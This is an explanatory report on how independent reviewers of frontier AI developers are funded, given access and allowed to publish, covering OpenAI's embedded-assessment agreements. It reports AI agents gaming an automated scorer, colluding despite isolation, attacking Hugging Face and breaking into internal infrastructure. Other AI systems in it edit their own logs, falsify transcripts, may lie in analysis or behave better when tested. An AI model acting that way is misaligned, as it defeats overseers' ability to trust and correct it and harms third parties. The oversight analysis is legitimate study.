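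A new AI review body might gain more from good news than a familiar organisation would, because people would know less about it. But the respondents read a single favourable sentence that nobody contradicted, whereas a real body that claimed to be open and efficient would face journalists, rivals and angry developers. The experiment also didn't test combinations of features, so it doesn't show whether adding a dozen seats would be worth the slower decisions. Still, founders would be unwise to treat seats as irrelevant, because Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer which found that involving civil society made people see global environmental governance as more legitimate.

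### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

The evidence about money is much stronger. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether choosing and paying these auditors differently would make them more honest.

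Under the old system, a factory chose an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. To keep auditors independent, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

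The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one for two years. It worked like this:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not refuse.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later.
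4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and that 73% were only just within it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

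The new system reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a fall of 28%. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

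An accurate report posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants, because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It could have a plant's electricity cut off, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the study.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They also argue that each change depends on the others. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts business even when someone repeats the readings. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If they are assigned at random but paid too little, they cannot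 afford to do the work.

J-PAL reports that the regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors with factories, which pay a fixed price. Industry evidently tolerates such a system, although adoption alone doesn't show that reports have stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

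### Would it work with few evaluators?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure a factory's pollution. The few dozen evaluators of frontier AI specialise in different dangers. If only three can properly test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer will soon know all three well, and random assignment won't surprise it much. Random assignment would still help, because the developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with the next contract.

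Yearly draws would also waste effort, because an AI evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's monitoring works and would lose much of that knowledge by moving on. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated markets like this one. Koivula and Tlaie would similarly let an evaluator stay with one developer for a set period before rotating. But rotation achieves little if the company chooses and pays the replacement. Gujarat's old system already limited how long an auditor could stay, and almost three in ten readings were still false.

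If the developer keeps a copy of the exact model, a second team could rerun an evaluation and compare the scores. It would be harder to check a judgement, such as whether a safeguard is good enough, because the second team's opinion can't be treated as the correct answer in the way a careful pollution reading nearly can.

The number of reviews matters too. In Gujarat, a team with 15 factories would produce about 360 readings a year, and repeating 20% of them would soon expose a habit of cheating. Suppose instead that an AI evaluator completes four reviews a year and wrongly clears a model 29% of the time. If a second team repeats a random 20% of reviews and always spots a mistake, the chance of catching at least one in a year is

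1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.29)⁴ ≈ 0.21

Repeating all four reviews raises the chance to about 75%. There are so few frontier models that a funder could afford to have every important review repeated, but this would take twice as many qualified evaluators.

A small market might also make evaluators more careful, since everyone would hear about a bad mistake. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better when there are few auditors, but they cite recent American history as a sign that even very concentrated markets need public oversight to keep reports reliable. The larger difference is that Gujarat had a regulator that could punish polluters. Assigning and paying AI evaluators centrally would probably make their reports more honest, but there is much less reason to expect developers to change their behaviour in response.

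### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Who would usually choose the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under review | The developer | The evaluator wants another contract |
| Philanthropic donors | The evaluator offers its services and the developer accepts or refuses | Donors have their own priorities and may stop giving |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Large contributors can threaten to leave |
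| Taxpayers, or a compulsory levy | A public authority | Politicians control the budget or the rules |

Developer fees are the simplest way to fund a review body, but also the most suspect. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts, and Andersen soon collapsed too. Banning reviewers from selling other services to the same client would remove part of the conflict of interest, but the client would still pay for the audit, and Gujarat's auditors misreported even though their audit fees were small.

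METR takes no fees. It tells potential donors that donations fund its work and that it will not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or gifts made at their direction. It seems to have tightened this rule. In an undated post, its founder Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

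METR relies on donations. Its *June 2026 progress report* credits generous donors and strong interest from candidates for a round of hiring that included researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. But METR competes for staff with AI companies, and Barnes described fundraising as a limit on recruitment, especially because pay at those companies is soaring.

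An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still have ties to them. METR relies on developers for access and free computing, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of their staff. It also disclosed, in a report that NPR cites, that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Donors can have their own interests too. Some of the largest supporters of AI safety work have also invested in AI companies. Donors may also care far more about human extinction than about, say, discrimination in hiring, and an evaluator that depends on them will tend to study what they care about.

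Epoch AI, the research institute behind several widely used AI benchmarks, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. The public learned only in December 2024, as OpenAI was announcing a record score on Epoch's difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath, that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of its problems. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known either, and Epoch apologised for not being more open. There was no proof that OpenAI had misused the problems, but people doubted the score. Disclosing the arrangement earlier would have harmed Epoch much less.

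### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. As of July 2025, when they wrote, that was $10 million to $50 million for a top company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

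Koivula and Tlaie model their proposed AI fund on the German inspection association TÜV. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An insurer that pays for explosions wants strict inspections. The AI fund would lose nothing directly if a model it had cleared caused a disaster, so Koivula and Tlaie also call for liability laws and for insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that pass credible reviews.

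The fund would probably run out of qualified people before it ran out of money. Suppose five companies each pay $30 million a year, and a thorough review takes 20 specialists one month. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, a review costs about $830,000 before computing, so the fund could pay for 180 reviews a year, or 90 if computing doubled the cost. The field could not staff even 90 serious reviews a year today, so the fund might do more good at first by training evaluators and offering them long contracts.

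Basing contributions on capital spending would also be unfair to companies that build their own data centres, because their rivals may rent computing power instead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. A levy on only what a company builds could miss much of that sum, so a levy on total computing costs would be fairer.

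The harder problem is that contributors could leave. If three developers provided most of the money, they could weaken the fund by withdrawing together, without interfering in a review. Multi-year contracts and a reserve would help. A government could go further by making the levy compulsory, so that a developer could not stop paying after a dispute with its reviewers.

Compulsory fees can still influence a reviewer. In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, and the agency accepted targets for finishing its reviews. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed their analysis. Developers paying for AI reviews would surely ask for deadlines too. The authority should be able to extend a review without losing its fee.

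Tax funding keeps a review body from depending on the industry. The British government used it to set up what is now its AI Security Institute, starting with £100 million in 2023. A public budget can pay for research that no developer wants, but a finance minister who needs savings or a president who dislikes the reviewers' conclusions could cut that budget. A levy that goes straight to the authority under a multi-year law would reduce both risks, though legislators could still change the law.

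### The "Who Can Say No?" term sheet

A draft term sheet by Rosenbacke and colleagues, from October 2026, sets rules for both membership and funding. The proposed body would ask developers and investors who has the authority to stop a dangerous system, then publish whether it judged each answer specific enough to check. It would not test models. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, an interest they disclose.

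The body would have five to seven members, with backgrounds in AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI. No developer or fund under review could have a seat. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. That rule would have protected the cyber board from a mass dismissal, but it would also make it hard to remove members who defended each other.

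A levy on participating developers and large investors would cover all of the body's costs, and the body would need two years of funding before it published its first judgement. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the money. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the only developers to join, they could provide at most 60%, and at least two investors would have to cover the rest. The cap limits the damage if one contributor leaves, but the three developers could still leave together.

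The investor's seat could be hard to fill. The largest funds own shares in most big companies, including AI developers, so many people with the right experience would come from a fund that owns part of a developer the body might judge. A retired fund manager could take the seat after a cooling-off period and after selling any shares in those developers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to have an independent internal team, paid from a pooled fund, with the power to stop certain actions. They test its independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". The term sheet specifies both for the outside body, but not who would appoint its first members. If the developers chose them, these members would owe their seats to the companies they judge, and would also have the power to remove any later member who proved too strict.

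## What the reviewers are allowed to see

A reviewer with a fixed term and secure pay still depends on the developer for evidence. Members of Meta's Oversight Board had those protections, but they ruled on Donald Trump's account without knowing how the company treated its prominent users. AI reviewers need more kinds of evidence than that board did, because a developer has many versions of each model, the data and code used to make them, records of how the models behaved, and staff who know things that nobody has written down.

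### What each kind of access can show

The hospital ordering agent from the earlier example sometimes edits its own log. A reviewer who can use only the finished model can run it a few hundred times and count the edits. But a rare fault may never appear in those runs, and a model that detects the test may behave better than usual.

The version that outsiders test may also differ from the one that customers get. In April 2026, experts at Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

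Checkpoints, saved copies of a model from earlier in its training, show how a fault developed. If a reviewer gives the same ordering task to ten checkpoints and only the last three edit their logs, something late in training probably taught the model to do it. OpenAI gave outside testers of its o3 model early checkpoints as well as the versions it was considering for launch, according to the company's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

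Training data and code can help explain the fault. If the training program rewarded the agent for clearing a backlog and never checked the log, for example, the reviewer would have a likely cause and could warn that other models trained the same way may share the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to make this kind of inquiry routine. Companies would record such incidents and study the worst ones in depth, asking what "motives" drove the model and how its training and use produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

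Logs show what the model did in real use. They may include its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which can suggest whether the agent edited the log by accident or to hide something. How much a clean set of logs proves depends on how many the reviewer reads. If a share p of all runs contains the fault, the chance that n randomly chosen runs contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. A reviewer who reads 300 logs and finds nothing can therefore be fairly confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of runs. In a million runs, 1% is still 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer drew the logs at random. If the developer picked them, 300 clean logs prove very little.

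Documents and staff show what the company knew and how it makes decisions. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own published safety rules. They sort the possible evidence into four groups:

- Structural sources show how the company means to govern itself, and include organisation charts and public statements.
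- Procedural sources show how it puts those intentions into practice, and include internal reports and system documentation.
- Operational sources show whether people follow the procedures, and include staff interviews.
- Technical sources include code and monitoring systems.

A "minimalist" review in their scheme uses only structural sources. The reviewer could confirm that the company's organizational chart includes a safety committee, but not whether the committee has ever met. A more ambitious review adds procedural sources and interviews, and a comprehensive one uses all four groups of sources. Interviews are valuable partly because employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. In the hospital example, the engineer's two paragraphs about log editing were in an internal channel for months, and a reviewer who could neither read the channel nor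 talk to her would not have learned of them.

### How sure an auditor can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper says the best current practice reaches this level and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and both need new technical methods and more cooperation.

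For the ordering agent, an auditor at AAL-1 might report that the developer's test results show no log editing, but only an auditor at AAL-4 could rule out that the developer had removed the bad results first.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a dangerous model may never go on sale. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A review limited to products awaiting launch would have missed it.

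They also want every finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. A pilot at OpenAI last summer shows how findings can go out of date. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July and earlier, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The summary they published on 22 October described a system that had since changed.

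*Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors on the staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work and better access if developers adopted the paper's recommendations. These contributors' experience also makes them good judges of what an auditor needs.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of outsiders working inside a frontier developer after an incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them under contract. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

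OpenAI let the reviewers examine the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a later starting date, 7 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers read did come from that day or later. The review did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that the whole episode lasted about two months.

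The team was supposed to have two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In its first private report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited it back on 5 and 6 August to answer them and run more experiments. The team noted in its second report that the records were incomplete. OpenAI then gave it a fuller set and two more days, 15 and 16 August.

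The extra time let the investigators correct at least one mistake. The agents' messages often mentioned "PHASEONE", which the investigators took to be a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the mistake would probably have gone into the public report.

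The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. The transcripts were extremely long. Even at two hours each, which may be too little for a careful reader, reading them all would take 2,600 hours, or 108 working days for three people. The team therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

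The AI agents were poor investigators. Greenblatt wrote in August that their output often missed key details, contained errors or was overconfident. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. The team did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have caught a lie. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated also had small parts that the agents had falsified.

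The investigators still learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, and agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. To learn this, the investigators needed the messages, the transcripts and OpenAI staff who could explain them, because no test of the finished models would have revealed it.

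The findings are much weaker on causes. Earlier training incidents were out of scope, so the team could report what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but not how training had produced this behavior. The team could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, and its data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. It also did not check OpenAI's own report, which it had not seen before publication. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

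Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data than it had first planned, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted reviewers to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, by law if companies would not volunteer it. Both reactions seem fair, since OpenAI shared records generously but chose the period they covered.

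### From the September pledges to the November agreements

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for embedded assessors at frontier developers and said that Anthropic would admit them whatever its rivals did. An embedded assessor is employed by an evaluator but works inside a developer, with access to some of its systems and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Anthropic's pledge as "employee-level access" and says that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

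Neither phrase has a settled meaning. Employees of a large company can't see everything, but they can usually search internal messages and ask colleagues questions without permission. METR suggested a workable definition in October, when it proposed a way of assessing the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include training code and the company's simulation tools. By this definition, someone studying deception would be entitled to see the records of a training run but not customers' bills.

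Anthropic, which chose Accenture for this work, had committed by 2025 to having outsiders check whether it follows its safety framework, according to Homewood and colleagues. For the most thorough of these reviews, they suggest pairing one of the four largest accounting firms with subject experts. A consulting firm like Accenture may be good at tracing how decisions pass through a company, but it would probably need help from such experts to judge whether a test for deception works.

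OpenAI took longer to name its assessors. On 22 September it published four areas for them to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October it dismissed three employees who worked on safety, who later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The NPR story gives no reason for the dismissals, and their timing alone does not show that they were connected to the researchers' support for outside access.

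OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then announced the agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table gives the terms as the company, the assessors and the press have described them.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Not given | Six weeks from early December | Not given |
| Scope | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can correct faults |
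| Systems | Selected models, including unreleased ones; checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| OpenAI staff | Those OpenAI has approved; others through OpenAI | Not given | Approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | Not given |

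In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. The program can also reward cheating, so METR's access to a whole training run is useful. METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's October proposal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for models trying to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. The team will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Studying training and staff use would have been useful in July, when the investigators could not look at earlier training.

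Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most candid of the announcements. The nonprofit says its access is not "employee-like". It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. OpenAI also vets Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's published terms don't mention interviews with OpenAI's employees.

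Goodfire's role looks more like consulting, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a future sale still gives it a reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI.

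Together, the four agreements appear to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors will see much more non-public material than most outsiders have, but each will see only part of it. METR might find a serious problem in the training run, and Transluce might find that OpenAI's tests are good at catching such problems. Neither would learn whether managers act on a bad test result when a launch is a week away.

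### What the critics want

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in which staff discuss their work.

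Approving staff in advance can hide a problem even when nobody intends it. Suppose 200 people worked on a training run and four of them know about a serious fault. If OpenAI approves 20 of the 200 without considering what they know, each of the four has a one-in-ten chance of being on the list. The chance that at least one is on it is about

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

so roughly two times in three, the assessors would speak to nobody who knew. Letting them pick 20 names at random would be no better. Their advantage would come from following leads, because the first person they interviewed might mention a colleague who had been worried in June. Under an approved list, they have to ask OpenAI before they can talk to that colleague, and so reveal what they have noticed.

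Under the rule for Apollo, the team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but is not on the list. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning would therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also has a process for assessors to get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. These replies partly address the complaint about the list, but OpenAI doesn't explain in them why assessors can't see internal messages or why Altman promised something else in September.

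Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to withdraw quietly. He argues that embedded auditors need employee-level access to do their job, and can't do it if a developer hires them for a specific task. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, similarly objects to the company having the final say over what each assessor examines. Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short of the pledge, but believes OpenAI deserves some credit because nobody forced it to admit credible outsiders.

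### Why evaluators accept these terms

The evaluators know that the terms are limited. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and says it will give it access to internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't agreed on the details. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain its conditions and limits essential. Wijk and colleagues thought that, despite its limits, the July investigation made later ones more likely.

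If these four had refused, OpenAI might have improved its offer, because it had promised an independent assessment in the White House Accord and needed respected assessors, or it might have found evaluators who asked for less. The agreements give the assessors something to bargain with next time. METR can point out that Apollo gets to talk to staff, Apollo can ask for METR's freedom to set its own priorities, and all of them can quote Altman.

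A pilot could become the permanent arrangement. Other developers could copy the approved list and the ban on internal messages, then describe both as standard practice. A deadline for wider access, or a list of what the next stage must include, would reduce this risk more than a shared intention to do better.

### What developers have reason to protect

Mother Jones reports that Apollo's announcement lets OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These concerns are legitimate, but a developer could also use any of them as an excuse.

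Trade secrets are probably the hardest to protect. AI companies worry that embedded assessors could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. An assessor who spends four months with OpenAI's training data may later work inside Google or take a job at Anthropic, and security searches can't stop her from taking what she remembers with her. OpenAI's announcement has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can slow this kind of leak but not prevent it.

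Security is a stronger reason to limit access to some material than to the rest. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer's notes could also help an attacker find weak points. They cite a study of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year across all those companies. The outside parties were presumably suppliers more often than reviewers, so the danger is real but does not justify keeping out reviewers, who can also find security holes before attackers do.

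Homewood and colleagues recommend precautions used in other sensitive industries. A company can record which files a reviewer opens, divide the work so that no reviewer sees everything, and keep sensitive documents in a guarded room. In the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the two researchers and lent them devices that never left the premises. Escorts are reasonable near servers, but employees may say less in front of them, so interviews should take place without an escort.

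Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse what the company can't share directly. The July investigation gives a reason for caution about using AI this way. The investigators discovered that their AI analysis was credulous by comparing it with the transcripts, and a reviewer who received only the summary couldn't make that comparison.

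Privacy is a good reason to withhold some logs, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. It matters less for the records of agents in training, which may contain no customer data. Slack messages are harder to share, because a channel about a training run may also mention someone's sick leave or a complaint about a colleague. OpenAI could let the assessors choose search terms, have a lawyer remove purely personal messages from the results, and ask the Safety and Security Committee to check a sample of what the lawyer removed. The assessors would still miss anything their search terms didn't catch, but they might find a note like the hospital engineer's.

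## What the reviewers may publish

Assessors inside OpenAI who find a note like that engineer's can make it public only if their contract allows it. These contracts usually promise "transparency", but the term covers several things, and a developer can grant some and refuse others.

### Four kinds of transparency

- Openness about members and interests tells readers who the reviewers are, who pays them and whom they have reason to please.
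- Openness about method tells readers which tests the reviewers ran, on which version of a model and for how long.
- Openness about findings tells readers what the reviewers concluded, including the bad news.
- Openness about what the reviewers were not shown tells readers which records, models and people the developer kept back. It also covers evidence that the developer had removed from the report.

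Evaluators already disclose their interests fairly well. Apollo Research says that it generally charges a market fee and refuses any payment that depends on the result. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, apart from computing, equipment and desks, and has a public Independence and Transparency Policy. But disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict was hidden and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Volunteers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate.

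Reviewers have to withhold some details of their methods, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to answer them. SecureBio therefore keeps one set of test tasks entirely to itself and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. It still publishes which evaluations it ran and the settings it used.

Outsiders who can't check the evidence most need reviewers to disclose what the developer withheld. If a developer holds back the logs from its worst week, an honest report can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. Readers can look up a reviewer's funders or ask another expert about the method, but only the reviewer and the developer know that the logs are missing.

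Readers don't seem to be good at inferring what a report leaves out. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was higher, and the second earned more if it was accurate. Anyone with a high number gained by showing it, so silence should have suggested a very low one. Players with low numbers did tend to stay silent, but the guessers still guessed too high. Reviewers may therefore help readers more by saying that something is missing than by leaving them to notice.

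A reviewer can also show where its conclusions depend on what the developer told it. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on the company's assertions about the model's training and expected abilities, and it listed them in the report. A sceptical reader can then judge how much of the conclusion holds without them.

### What the November agreements allow

The right to publish was in dispute until shortly before OpenAI signed. Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter calling for evaluators to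 control their own findings.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. Requiring approval for new evaluators' reports is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it gives the least freedom to the evaluators with the shortest track records, whose reports outsiders have the least reason to believe.

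All four of OpenAI's November assessors may publish after the company redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in more detail, Apollo in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
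| Protection for unfavourable findings | OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, but the published terms have no specific rule |
| What staff say in conversation | Publishable only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Not mentioned |
| Results on internal-only models | No general ban mentioned | Not publishable |
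| What readers may learn about gaps | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined an attestation | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Who gets the full version | Not mentioned | The Safety and Security Committee |

Apollo's rule on unfavourable findings is the most valuable clause in the table, but OpenAI could follow it and still weaken a finding. OpenAI can't remove the sentence "training rewarded deception" for being embarrassing, but it may be able to remove the training data that proves it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also distinguishes between Apollo's conclusions, which are its own, and the supporting evidence, whose publication OpenAI can limit.

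Transluce's agreement allows redaction on a very broad ground, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. The bar on publishing findings about internal-only models is a bigger loss. An internal prototype was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, and if Transluce found the same tendencies in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public. Transluce will at least describe its working conditions in the final report, using the AEF-1 standard.

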